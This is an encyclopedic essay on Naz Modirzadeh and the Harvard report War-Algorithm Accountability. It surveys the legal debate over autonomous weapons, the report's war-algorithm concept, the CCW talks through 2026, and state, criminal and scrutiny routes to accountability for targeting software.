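# Naz Modirzadeh on war-algorithm accountability under international law

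## Naz Modirzadeh, her Harvard program and the 2016 debate on autonomous weapons

Naz K. Modirzadeh is a scholar of public international law at Harvard Law School and the founding director of its Program on International Law and Armed Conflict (PILAC). In August 2016 she, Dustin A. Lewis and Gabriella Blum published *War-Algorithm Accountability*, a report on how international law might hold people and states accountable for algorithms used in war. Governments, campaigners and lawyers had by then been arguing for about four years over autonomous weapons, which are roughly weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Some wanted a treaty to ban them before any army fielded one, while others thought the existing laws of war could govern them. Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh objected that nobody had settled what counted as an autonomous weapon. They proposed that lawyers look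 instead at "war algorithms", meaning algorithms in computer code that take effect through a built system and can operate in relation to armed conflict, whether or not that system is a weapon.

### Career and earlier scholarship

Modirzadeh earned a political science degree from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1999 and a law degree from Harvard in 2002, according to Harvard Law School's profile, *Naz K. Modirzadeh*. For about a decade she did mostly applied research and policy work with humanitarian organisations, parties to conflicts and affected communities, mainly in Afghanistan, the Middle East and North Africa. Her employers included Human Rights Watch, which later led the campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons, and the American University in Cairo, where she was an assistant professor and directed the graduate program in international human rights law. By 2010 she was at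 Harvard's Program on Humanitarian Policy and Conflict Research. She then led a project at the law school on how counterterrorism rules affect humanitarian work in war zones.

She joined the Harvard Law School faculty as a lecturer in the fall of 2014, the year PILAC opened, and became a professor of practice in May 2016. As of late 2026 she still holds that post and directs PILAC, and is also interim vice dean for the graduate program and international legal studies. She sits on the board of trustees of the International Crisis Group, which works to prevent wars, and on the editorial board of the *International Review of the Red Cross*.

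Her early scholarship concerned two bodies of law meant to protect people in wartime. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties fight. Human rights law governs how a state treats the people under its power, and courts and scholars had come to apply it alongside IHL, even to soldiers operating abroad. Modirzadeh (2010) argued in *The Dark Sides of Convergence* that applying the two in parallel served Iraqi civilians as badly as it served American soldiers. She aimed the criticism at liberal, humanitarian-minded lawyers, because she thought their intricate arguments for bringing battlefield violations before human rights courts might harm the aims they cared about. The article won the Lieber Prize of the American Society of International Law's group on armed conflict.

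Four years later, Modirzadeh (2014) pressed the point further in *Folk International Law and Syrian Airstrikes*. There she summarized a longer article in which she argued that the dispute over American targeted killing had drawn human rights advocates in the United States into a "bizarre legal admixture" of human rights law, IHL and the rules on resorting to force. The 2016 report has three authors, with Lewis listed first, so it would be a stretch to derive it from these articles. But the question of how these bodies of law are combined bears directly on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) bases its case against them on human rights law, arguing that this law applies in wartime as well as in peacetime. Modirzadeh's article warns of the possible harms of that kind of argument.

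### The program at Harvard

PILAC began in 2014 with seed money from the Swiss foreign ministry. Just Security's *Welcome to Harvard Law School's Program on International Law and Armed Conflict* named Blum and Modirzadeh as its heads and listed its first topics: humanitarian protection in territory that armed groups control, medical care for wounded fighters, and the information a commander needs before launching an attack. Blum, who holds a Harvard chair in human rights and humanitarian law, is the faculty director. Lewis was a senior researcher when the 2016 report came out, did much of the explaining of it to the press, and later became research director.

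The program publishes research and briefs people who might use it, including diplomats, military lawyers, UN officials and aid organisations. In the first half of 2016 it planned four working lunches on IHL and the protection of civilians with the Belgian, Norwegian and Swiss missions to the UN in New York, and it was still briefing missions there in 2019. Modirzadeh has briefed the Security Council, the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council.

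HLS PILAC's *About PILAC* states that the program "does not engage in advocacy" and takes no institutional position on contentious questions, though its contributors may hold their own views. Lewis told Inverse, in *War Algorithms Will Save Lives Unless They Kill Us All*, that the program backed neither a ban on war algorithms nor any particular way of regulating them. This stance is easy to miss because the law school's International Human Rights Clinic, a separate body, co-wrote the founding document of the campaign for a ban. In *War-Algorithm Accountability*, a notice with the same title as the report, Anderson (2016) warned readers not to confuse the two Harvard bodies.

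### What the law of war asks of an attacker

Both camps argued from the same few rules of IHL. The rule of distinction requires an attacker to aim only at combatants and military objects, and forbids attacks that do not discriminate between these and civilians. Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful: the attacker must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. There is no accepted formula for this comparison. Anderson and Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it one of apples and oranges, and some military lawyers reason from one past case to the next. The rule of precautions requires an attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

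These rules still permit a great deal of killing. A police officer in peacetime may generally use lethal force only as a last resort against a threat to life, but a soldier in war may kill an enemy combatant who poses no immediate threat, unless the enemy has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight. An attack may also be lawful even if the attacker foresees some civilian deaths. IHL is designed to limit the damage of war, on the assumption that wars will happen. Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh concluded in the HLS PILAC report that because the law contemplates destruction on a wide scale, a system that fails, or that an enemy hacks or deceives, may do far more harm in war than in peace.

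### The case for a ban

The public campaign started with *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report that Human Rights Watch wrote with the Harvard clinic and released on 19 November 2012. The report was about "fully autonomous weapons", future machines that would choose and fire on targets without human intervention. *Losing Humanity* argued that these machines could not tell soldiers from civilians well enough or exercise the human judgment that proportionality requires. It added that they would lack compassion and other human qualities that sometimes restrain soldiers where the law does not, and that the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for unlawful killings by these machines would weaken the law itself.

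The argument for acting early was political. Many experts then thought full autonomy was 20 to 30 years away, but Steve Goose, Human Rights Watch's arms director, expected countries to be much harder to persuade once they had invested. In the release that accompanied the report, he spoke of the need to stop these weapons "before they show up in national arsenals" (Human Rights Watch, 2012). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition coordinated by Human Rights Watch, launched in April 2013. In May, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, Christof Heyns, called for national moratoria. That November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons, agreed to hold a first meeting of experts in Geneva the next spring.

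Scientists joined in on somewhat different grounds. In an open letter of 28 July 2015, hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2015), they wrote little about distinction or proportionality and a good deal about an arms race. They compared themselves with the chemists and biologists who had supported the bans on chemical and biological weapons. By the institute's count, 20,171 people signed, including 2,981 researchers in AI and robotics. They wanted to prohibit "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" excludes defences against incoming missiles.

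In December 2016, a few months after the PILAC report, Human Rights Watch (2016) responded to growing criticism of the campaign for a ban. It published rebuttals of 16 of its critics' arguments and maintained that a ban was both advantageous and feasible.

### The case for using the law that exists

The most pointed legal reply came from Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College, who later became PILAC's first fellow. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Schmitt (2013) accused *Losing Humanity* of confusing two questions. One is whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, as biological weapons are even when an army uses them against enemy troops. The other is whether someone has used a lawful weapon unlawfully, as when a soldier shoots a civilian with a rifle. Schmitt allowed that some conceivable autonomous weapons might be unlawful in themselves, but he thought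 most problems would involve unlawful use, which IHL already covers. He added that if these weapons really could not meet the legal standards that Human Rights Watch cited, they were already illegal and no new treaty was needed to ban them.

That is logically right, but it does less damage to Goose's argument, which was about procurement. A treaty that names a future weapon gives a defence ministry more reason to stop building it than a general rule that the weapon might or might not satisfy. Schmitt replied that a ban was premature because no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage, and that prohibiting the whole class on speculation would mean giving up any that might spare civilians better than existing weapons.

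Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, both American law professors, thought automation would arrive in small steps, with no clear line to cross. They imagined a scouting robot that accompanies infantry through a town. At first it detects the signature of an enemy weapon and a soldier decides whether to fire. In a later version the robot starts the attack and the soldier can only veto it. Later still it fires on its own, and needs permission only when the expected civilian harm exceeds a set level. With such gradual changes, it is hard to say at which step a ban would begin.

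Anderson and Waxman also thought early systems could be lawful without solving the hard problems. A designer need not program proportionality if the machine is barred from firing when it detects any human within a fixed radius of the target. A system that would be unlawful in street fighting might be lawful against a submarine with no civilians for miles. Machines also feel neither panic nor the urge for revenge. They therefore wanted states to rely on the legal reviews of new weapons that the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires, and to build up shared standards as the technology developed. They conceded that engineers were a long way from a machine that could judge proportionality among a dense civilian population, and they expected that someone would eventually sell a weapon that was not designed to do so.

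Much of this quarrel was over forecasts. Anderson and Waxman were right that the evidence in 2012 did not support the claim that no machine will ever satisfy IHL, but it did not support confidence that precise and restrained machines were coming either. The main disagreement was over who should bear the risk of being wrong. The regulators' arguments also mostly failed to address some opponents' objection that it is wrong in itself to let a machine take a human life, however well it performs. Anderson and Waxman admitted that this objection is difficult to answer, because it ends in a principle that a person either accepts or does not. They could reply only that attitudes may shift as people come to trust driverless cars and surgical robots.

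### A dispute without an agreed object

Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh thought the split between "ban" and "regulate" too crude, since many serious contributors fitted neither camp. Their main complaint was that the two sides had not agreed on "what, exactly, is meant to be prohibited or regulated". Some people used "autonomous weapon" to mean an automated component of an existing weapon, while others meant a platform that could sense, learn and launch attacks by itself. In *Accountability for Algorithmic Autonomy in War*, a short summary of their findings, Blum, Lewis and Modirzadeh (2016) reported that they had profiled more than three dozen weapons and systems that at least one commentator had described as autonomous.

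The Phalanx, a gun that defends warships by detecting and shooting down incoming missiles, shows why the definition mattered. In 2012 the US Department of Defense defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets" without further human input. Anderson and Waxman counted the Phalanx as an existing example, but *Losing Humanity*, as Schmitt pointed out, excluded such automatic defences. So a lawyer who cited the Phalanx to defend autonomous weapons was defending something the campaign had not attacked.

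The complaint is a little overstated, because the campaign did have a definition. Its launch statement, quoted in Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, described weapons "able to select and attack targets without any human intervention", which is close to the Pentagon's wording. But it was unclear what counted as intervention, for example whether a sailor who switches the gun on and can switch it off again is intervening or only watching. By 2016, about two dozen states had endorsed "meaningful human control" as the standard without saying what it meant. The definition was still in dispute in 2025, when *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* accused critics of defining autonomous weapons too broadly.

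The three authors saw this as a practical problem for lawyers. A lawyer can usually begin assessing a weapon without understanding its engineering, by finding the relevant rule and applying it to the circumstances. But the lawyer must first know what kind of thing the weapon is, and with autonomous weapons nobody could say. The Geneva talks were also too narrow, because they took place under a treaty on weapons, and the same software might also guard a detainee or direct medical supplies. Focusing on algorithms did not commit the authors to favoring regulation over a ban. Lewis told Inverse that once lawyers had identified the right thing to examine, they could decide how to regulate it and consider "even whether to pursue a ban".

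## War algorithms or autonomous weapons: what the law should look at

The 2016 report defines a war algorithm as an algorithm that is expressed in computer code, takes effect through a "constructed system", and is "capable of operating in relation to armed conflict".

An algorithm is a set of step-by-step instructions for solving a problem. The first condition excludes algorithms that people carry out themselves, as when a gunner works out a range from a printed table. The same calculation meets the condition once a programmer puts it into a fire-control computer.

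The constructed system is the built thing through which the code acts on the world. The report's examples include stationary turrets, missile systems, and vehicles with or without a crew. In *War algorithms and international law*, an interview with the humanitarian professionals' association PHAP, Lewis explained that the phrase "constructed system" avoided the need to decide what counts as a robot. Lewis told Inverse that the platform must gather information and help make a choice that comes at least partly from the algorithm, a requirement that is not in the definition. That requirement is close to what HLS PILAC calls its "foundational technological concern", a system's ability to help make and carry out a choice without further human intervention.

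The third condition is the widest. "Capable of" covers software that nobody designed for war, as Lewis confirmed to Inverse, and "in relation to" covers software that runs far from any fighting, for instance in a supply depot.

### Four test cases

The table applies the definition to four systems, and compares the results with the usual idea of an autonomous weapon.

| System | War algorithm? | Autonomous weapon? |
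|---|---|---|
| Turret that shoots down incoming missiles | Yes | Disputed, because some definitions leave out automatic defences |
| Software that labels what appears in drone video | Yes | No, because it attacks nothing |
| Program that allocates medical supplies in a war zone | Yes | No |
| Civilian navigation app | Yes, on the literal wording | No |

More recent wording from Geneva would probably settle the turret's status. The Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS (GGE) discusses these weapons under the CCW. Its working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained in September 2026 that a system still fits this description if people choose only a category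 of targets and the system determines which objects within it to engage. A sailor who switches on a gun that fires at incoming missiles is making roughly that kind of choice.

The wider concept can cover violations of IHL that involve no weapon, as the medical program shows. IHL requires the parties to treat the wounded in order of medical urgency, whichever side they fought for. A program that ranked enemy wounded lower could lead a hospital to break that rule.

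The navigation app is a difficult case because an army driver can use it to route a convoy, which makes it "capable of operating" in relation to armed conflict. The same is true of a spreadsheet or a weather model. Replacing "capable of operating" with "used" would exclude the app until a driver opened it for the convoy. But it would also exclude a targeting program until an army ran it, and the authors wanted to hold people answerable for design and development as well as use. Limiting the definition to systems that act without further human intervention, a stated concern of the authors, would exclude the app because the driver decides whether to follow its directions. But it might also exclude software that labels drone video, which the authors soon treated as a leading example, because an analyst looks at the labels before anyone acts on them. The definition is therefore more useful for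 identifying what lawyers should examine than for settling what a rule should cover.

### What the report contains

The text takes up only about 100 of the document's 244 pages, as Anderson noted. Most of the rest is tables of what states said at the 2015 and 2016 CCW meetings, and there is a bibliography of over 400 sources. The text explains recent advances in machine learning, profiles existing weapons, and compares how Switzerland, the Netherlands, France, the United Kingdom and the United States approach autonomy in war.

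"War-Algorithm Accountability" then goes through the branches of international law that might apply, from IHL to the law of outer space. HLS PILAC looked for a customary rule on autonomous weapons, meaning one that binds states because they consistently follow it and regard it as law, and found none yet. The last part of the report sketches three routes to accountability. HLS PILAC acknowledges that much of its legal discussion is limited to autonomous weapons, since states and commentators had written mostly about those, so a good part of the report surveys the debate it proposes to recast.

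### Why the authors looked beyond weapons

One reason was the lack of an agreed definition. States and commentators disagreed about what they were discussing, as well as what to call it. Some discussed "lethal autonomous robots" and others "intelligent partnerships", a phrase that need not refer to weapons.

Another reason was that much of the technology is dual-use, which means it has both civilian and military applications, and it often starts in companies or universities. The report's example is a Ford research car whose four roof-mounted laser sensors could together record 2.5 million points a second. The technology is also modular, so engineers can move a component from one system to another. For example, an army could take software that lets a delivery drone recognise and avoid people, and use it to find people to attack. A rule about weapons would apply only once someone had joined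 the software to a weapon, by which time the software might be widely on sale. HLS PILAC warned that a focus on weapons alone "might thwart attempts at regulation" for this reason.

When Modirzadeh and Lewis presented the report to humanitarian workers in late 2016, they also pointed to what armies do besides attacking. The summary in PHAP's *Expert Briefing* mentions guarding and transporting detainees, providing medical care and delivering aid, all of which IHL regulates in detail.

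Christopher Ford, a military professor at the US Naval War College, doubted that algorithms were the right focus. "The algorithm is just a computer program", he told Inverse, adding that armed forces had used such programs for decades and that the interesting questions began with machine learning. Modirzadeh and her co-authors partly shared this view, as they were most concerned about systems that learn and whose choices people may be unable to anticipate or explain. But their definition of a war algorithm does not mention learning, so it covers both a decades-old missile-defence program and a neural network trained last month. Ford's criticism of the definition is therefore fair, but it applies less to the authors' concern about learning systems.

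### The Pentagon's video project

In April 2017 the US Department of Defense set up an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven, which was waiting for Congress to transfer $70 million. Two months later, Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2017) argued in *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic-Warfare Team* that the team embodied their concept of a war algorithm.

American drones were recording more video over Iraq and Syria than analysts could comfortably watch, and the team's modest first job was to supply software to ease the load. It planned three 90-day phases. In the first, it would organise the labelling of data and develop or buy algorithms. In the second, it would work out how much computing power the algorithms needed, and in the third, it would build them into existing intelligence projects.

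A rule on autonomous weapons would not cover any of this, because none of it is a weapon. But the authors asked what the labels might be. Under IHL, whether soldiers may attack a person depends largely on that person's status. The rule of distinction protects civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities, and medical and religious personnel have special protection. Labelling people in the video as members of such groups is a step towards deciding whom to attack, even if an officer makes that decision weeks later. The authors also raised the possibility that the labels would inform judgments of "hostile intent", on which American rules for opening fire partly depend.

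They conceded that human analysts find these judgments hard too. But they argued that armies know how to train analysts and investigate them afterwards, whereas nobody had settled what "training" or "accountability" would mean for the software.

The argument assumes that the project's labels recorded people's legal status, which Lewis and colleagues did not report. A label that says only "truck" or "person" does much less than that. The researchers had better evidence of where the work was heading, because Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, whose task was to find the team's technology, spoke openly of applying it to targeting as well as to intelligence and logistics. The article is therefore right that software can shape an attack long before it reaches a weapon, and that lawyers who wait until then will start late.

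### The case for keeping to weapons

The organisations that want a treaty have asked only for rules on weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) asks for a binding instrument "to regulate autonomous weapons systems", and the Stop Killer Robots coalition asks for much the same.

There are good reasons to focus on autonomous weapons. Under a treaty, a defence ministry has to know what it may not build or use, and other governments need to be able to say when it has broken the rule. A machine that picks out and attacks targets by itself is fairly easy to define, at least compared with "any algorithm capable of operating in relation to armed conflict". Attack is also the gravest of the functions at issue because nobody can reverse a death, whereas a court can order the release of a wrongly held detainee and a late shipment of bandages may still be of use.

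Another objection, which neither organisation raises, is that a concept covering nearly all military software may be too broad to guide any particular rule. Software that aims a missile and software that stocks a field hospital fall under different duties, so a single rule for both would have to be very general. It might require armies to use software lawfully and with care, which IHL already demands. Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh could answer that they never proposed a single rule. They asked whether algorithms can be regulated at all and, if so, how, and they listed several means, including codes of conduct and software designed for easier auditing. That is a good answer for research, but a diplomat drafting a treaty would still have to divide the subject, and weapons would be an obvious first part.

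The weapons frame is also wider in one respect. Human Rights Watch objects to the use of autonomous weapons by police as well as in war, while the Harvard definition covers a police machine only if it could be used in an armed conflict.

### Reception

Anderson, who had argued alongside Waxman that existing law should govern autonomous weapons, welcomed the report in October 2016 as "an important, original intervention" and broadly agreed with its approach. His different views on the law of war might lead him to other legal conclusions, though he thought this unsurprising and not very interesting. He also suspected that he disagreed with the report's use of ideas of accountability to bridge the gap between people and machines. He put off any detailed criticism, however, so his review does little to test the concept.

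There is less evidence that the term itself caught on. Lewis and colleagues pointed in 2017 to a series on the news site Breaking Defense titled "The War Algorithm", and the Harvard program kept the phrase for its own later projects. Others who wrote about similar software used other terms. The Royal Australian Air Force's *Algorithmic Warfare* (2021) argues that defence debates confuse technologies with military capabilities, much as the Harvard authors had. It recommends "algorithmic warfare" as a clearer term, but traces that term to Project Maven. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reviews the software as "decision-support systems", now the usual name for programs that advise people who then decide. That category is narrower than "war algorithm" and easier to write a rule about.

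### Software that proposes targets

The best evidence for the approach in "War-Algorithm Accountability" comes from recent wars. In Gaza, the Israeli army used a program known as the Gospel to propose targets for officers to approve. The program is plainly a war algorithm, but because a person approves each target, it is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definitions. It certainly isn't one under the narrow definition that Sowemimo (2026) attributes to Israel, Russia and the United States, among others, which covers only fully autonomous systems.

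Another reason to prefer the wider frame is that a rule that applies only when a machine attacks would miss errors made while its software was being trained. An article in Responsible Statecraft discusses "signature strikes", in which forces attack people because their behaviour fits a pattern. It cites a 2015 finding by the Stimson Center, a research institute, that such strikes confused civilian conduct with combatant conduct in certain cultures, and warns that software trained on those campaigns could repeat the mistake. Laurie Blank of Emory University says in the article that errors of this kind enter during training, years before a strike.

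The law still applies when software proposes targets. The officer who approves a strike must take precautions and judge proportionality, just as if a human analyst had suggested the target. But there are no rules written for the software, for example on how its makers should test it or how much time an officer should spend checking its proposals.

States have begun to discuss these matters, but separately from autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on artificial intelligence in the military domain. It asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, with a specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. The resolution is not binding, but it suggests that the authors were right about how much the Geneva talks left out, and that states could take up the rest without giving up the category of autonomous weapons.

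### The Geneva talks, 2016 to 2026

The parties to the CCW created the Group of Governmental Experts in December 2016, four months after the Harvard report "War-Algorithm Accountability" came out. "War-Algorithm Accountability" had predicted that attempts at a treaty might stall, as similar efforts on cyber warfare had, because of the missing definition, poor technical knowledge, states' secrecy about their technology, and uncertainty over who would gain most from these weapons and for how long.

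The prediction held for years. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Its members adopted eleven nonbinding guiding principles in 2019, and the 2021 review conference ended without an agreement to negotiate. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature", which let states draft the contents of a treaty without agreeing that it would be one. The quotation comes from the United Nations (2026) transcript of the September 2026 session, where the chair read it out.

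The group made more progress under this mandate than the Harvard authors might have expected. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, organised the work around the rolling text. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes the September 2025 session, which still involved long technical arguments over how to characterise the weapons and over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". By December the group had provisional consensus on a characterisation, though no part of the text would be final until all of it was agreed.

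The seventh review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Midway through, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, according to a Reuters story that The News International ran under the title *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), and the talks ended after four in the morning.

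The 128 parties agreed to spend the next two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument, but left open whether it would be binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had refused the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). He expected the work to distinguish weapons that IHL already forbids from those it allows but states could regulate. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down". Some observers and former military officials want states to consider a new process outside the CCW, in which no single government could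 veto the outcome. States made the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions that way, though several major military powers never joined them.

*War-Algorithm Accountability* predicted frustration, and so far it has been right, since there is still no binding treaty. Its diagnosis was less accurate. It said in 2016 that legal analysis could not proceed without a threshold classification, yet states worked out a provisional one while discussing only weapons. The November 2026 decision was weakened because powerful states refused to be bound. A broader subject would not have helped, because governments that reject limits on one class of weapon are unlikely to accept them on all their military software.

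But the characterisation also limits what states can achieve in the next two years. It describes systems that engage a target without human intervention, so it does not cover a program that proposes targets to an officer. Stop Killer Robots seems aware of this difficulty. After the conference, its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, spoke of autonomous weapons technology "including AI in the targeting cycle", which is wider than the states' text. Unless the states change that text, an instrument on autonomous weapons could enter into force and leave the Gospel under the general rules of IHL, as it is now.

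## Who answers when a war algorithm causes unlawful harm

The general rules of IHL apply when an officer approves a target that the Gospel proposed, but that leaves open who must answer if the software was wrong and civilians die. Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh began from a broad idea of accountability, in which anyone with power over a war algorithm, whether as its designer, developer or user, has a "duty to account" for how they exercise it. HLS PILAC mentions developers, operators, lawyers, industry bodies, political authorities and members of armed groups among those with such power, as well as states and their armed forces. This duty is wider than legal guilt, since a programmer might owe an explanation for a design choice that broke no law.

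Modirzadeh and her co-authors thought that learning systems challenge four concepts the law relies on to hold anyone answerable. Attribution means treating an act as the act of a particular person or state. Control is the power to direct or stop a system. Foreseeability is whether a person could have expected what the system would do, and reconstructability is whether investigators can find out afterwards why it did it.

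An ordinary artillery piece raises few difficulties over any of these. Its crew belongs to a known unit and fires on orders, range tables predict roughly where a shell will land, and an investigator can compare the orders with the crater. But when software has learned to recognise vehicles from thousands of images, nobody wrote the rule it applies, so even its makers may not know how it will label a vehicle unlike those in the images. Control over it is divided among the people who labelled the images, the engineers who trained it and the officer at the screen. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) add in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that if such a system has changed since a strike, analysts may struggle to reconstruct how it worked at the time.

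HLS PILAC outlines three routes to accountability: state responsibility, individual criminal responsibility and what it calls scrutiny governance. A hypothetical case shows how they differ. An army buys targeting software from a private contractor. The software scans drone video and marks a van as a military vehicle. An officer looks at the screen for a few seconds and approves a strike. The strike kills the family inside, who were driving to market.

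### The state

A lawyer who pursues the state must identify the applicable rule, show a breach, attribute the breach to the state, consider any excuses and then seek a remedy. There is no customary rule on autonomous weapons to invoke, as the authors found in 2016, so the lawyer has to rely on the general rules of IHL, mainly distinction and precautions. A rule on autonomous weapons would not have covered the van's software anyway, because an officer approved the strike.

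Attributing the officer's approval to the state is the easy step. Article 4 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility treats the conduct of a state's organs as the state's own, and an army is such an organ. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) applies the same reasoning to systems that carry out an attack by themselves.

The contractor complicates the case only if the lawyer wants to attribute the company's own conduct, such as careless testing, to the state. Article 8 covers private parties that a state directs or controls. But in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that even financing and equipping a group and selecting its targets did not amount to "effective control". The lawyer would do better to argue that the army itself was at fault for fielding software it had not checked properly.

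Breach is harder to establish. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) argues that killing a harmless family may not violate the rule of distinction, because it is defensible to say that an honest and reasonable mistake of fact does not breach the rule. She cites a 2005 award in which the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission looked for an intention to target civilians, and the official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States. Other scholars read the rule as objective, so that a mistaken attack on civilians is still a breach.

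If Pacholska is right, the case depends on precautions, particularly whether the officer did everything feasible to verify the target. A glance of a few seconds was probably a breach if the drone could have followed the van for another ten minutes. If the van was speeding towards a checkpoint and the officer had no other source of information, the glance may not have been a breach, in which case the state would bear no responsibility.

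The state might plead an excuse. A simple mechanical failure usually counts as force majeure, an event beyond the state's control. That excuse does not fit the van case very well, because the software ran as its makers built it and made a kind of error they could have measured. Pacholska leaves open whether wrong intelligence from an AI system is a mistake of fact or a technical error, but warns against treating every malfunction as a technical error.

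If the lawyer succeeds at every step, the state owes reparation. But somebody has to bring the claim before a body with power to hear it, and Pacholska calls the claims commission's mandate to judge such violations "exceedingly rare". Armies sometimes pay families *ex gratia* (without admitting legal responsibility). They do so after both obvious violations and honest mistakes, so a payment is weak evidence of whether a strike was lawful.

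### The people involved

A prosecutor must prove that someone committed an international crime within the court's jurisdiction, and then address any justification or excuse. In the van case, the first step is difficult because war crimes under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally require intent and knowledge. The officer meant to destroy the van but believed it was military, and so did not intend to attack civilians.

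Suppose the officer knew the software mislabelled one vehicle in ten. The officer then knew there was a risk, but not that this van held a family. Scharf and Bazzy acknowledge that recklessness and negligence are typically not enough for many international crimes. The programmer is even further from the required state of mind, since they may have finished the work years earlier without hearing of the road or the van.

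The officer's commander, who let subordinates approve strikes in seconds, may look most blameworthy. A commander is liable for subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. But this liability requires a crime by a subordinate, so it doesn't apply if the officer committed none. The prosecutor could try to charge the commander directly, but would then face the same difficulty over intent.

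The opposite danger is that the officer takes all the blame. PILAC cites the researcher M.C. Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility when a complex automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A court-martial that punished the officer for carelessness might satisfy the public without anyone asking why the army had bought the software or allowed so little time to check it.

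### Scrutiny without proof of guilt

Scrutiny governance covers monitoring, review and regulation that do not depend on proving anyone liable. HLS PILAC's examples include independent monitors, non-binding resolutions, codes of conduct, self-regulation by technologists, and technical design that makes algorithms easier to audit. In the case of the van, the software could log what it displayed and how long the officer looked at it. An outside monitor could compare the software's labels with what investigators found on the ground, and the contractor's engineers could refuse to release a version that nobody could audit.

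These measures might uncover the fault and prevent the next strike even if nobody had broken the law. They could also strengthen a formal case. A log showing that the drone had ten minutes to spare would be good evidence that the officer failed to take feasible precautions. If it showed that an analyst had warned of a family inside, the officer could no longer plead an honest mistake. On their own, though, these measures would give the relatives at most an explanation, and the army could still classify the log.

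### How serious is the accountability gap?

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard's human rights clinic, argues that fully autonomous weapons create a serious accountability gap. The person who launches such a weapon may not know whom it will kill, and nobody can punish the machine. Programmers, manufacturers and soldiers could therefore all escape criminal and civil liability. Harvard Law School listed the consequences as "no deterrence of future crimes, no retribution for victims".

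The van strike suggests that this worry is sound but that full autonomy is not its only source. An officer approved the strike, and the criminal case still stalled. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have helped the family, which supports the Harvard authors' wider frame. Human Rights Watch's argument is also mainly about people and companies. Pacholska notes that the group accepted that lawyers could "relatively easily" assign responsibility to the state using the weapon.

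Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, thinks critics have compared autonomous weapons with an ideal rather than with human soldiers. Heller (2023) points out that the law already lets many deaths go unpunished. If a normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians, the soldier who fired it without suspecting a fault is not a criminal. Nor is a soldier who attacks a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank". For Heller, an accountability gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the one that exists with human soldiers. On this view, the family in the van is no worse off than if a tired analyst had made the same error. Heller thinks the gap may well be smaller with autonomous weapons, because he expects machines to misidentify fewer targets.

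Bo replied in 2025 in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, agreeing that a gap already exists but denying that anyone should accept it as inevitable. She also rejects the comparison between humans and autonomous weapons, because many armies are combining people with software rather than replacing them. Human choices shape the training data, and the software shapes what officers decide, so it is often impossible to label an error as human or mechanical. According to reports from Gaza, officers spent about 20 seconds, mostly checking that the target was male, on each person marked by Lavender, a program that flagged suspected militants.

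Bo fears that responsibility may become so diffuse that it disappears, or may fall on the wrong person. Studies found that people still blamed the pilot for some aviation accidents after control had largely passed to automated systems. Bo expects prosecutors to focus on failures of supervision and on what a user could have foreseen, rather than on an intention to kill civilians. No court has yet tried such a case. Heller answered his critics in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the closing article of the same symposium.

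Heller is right that an imperfect machine is not objectionable merely because it leaves some deaths unpunished. But his comparison requires knowing how often similar strikes hit civilians by mistake with and without the software, and armies do not publish those figures. Bo notes that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Even a lower error rate would not settle the matter, because software can also multiply the number of strikes. If, hypothetically, analysts proposed 50 targets and got 10% wrong, they would make five errors, while a program that proposed 5,000 and got 5% wrong would make 250. The concern is realistic. Scharf and Bazzy, relying on press reports, write that the Gospel raised the number of proposed targets from tens a year to hundreds a day.

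### Does the gap lie in the law of war itself?

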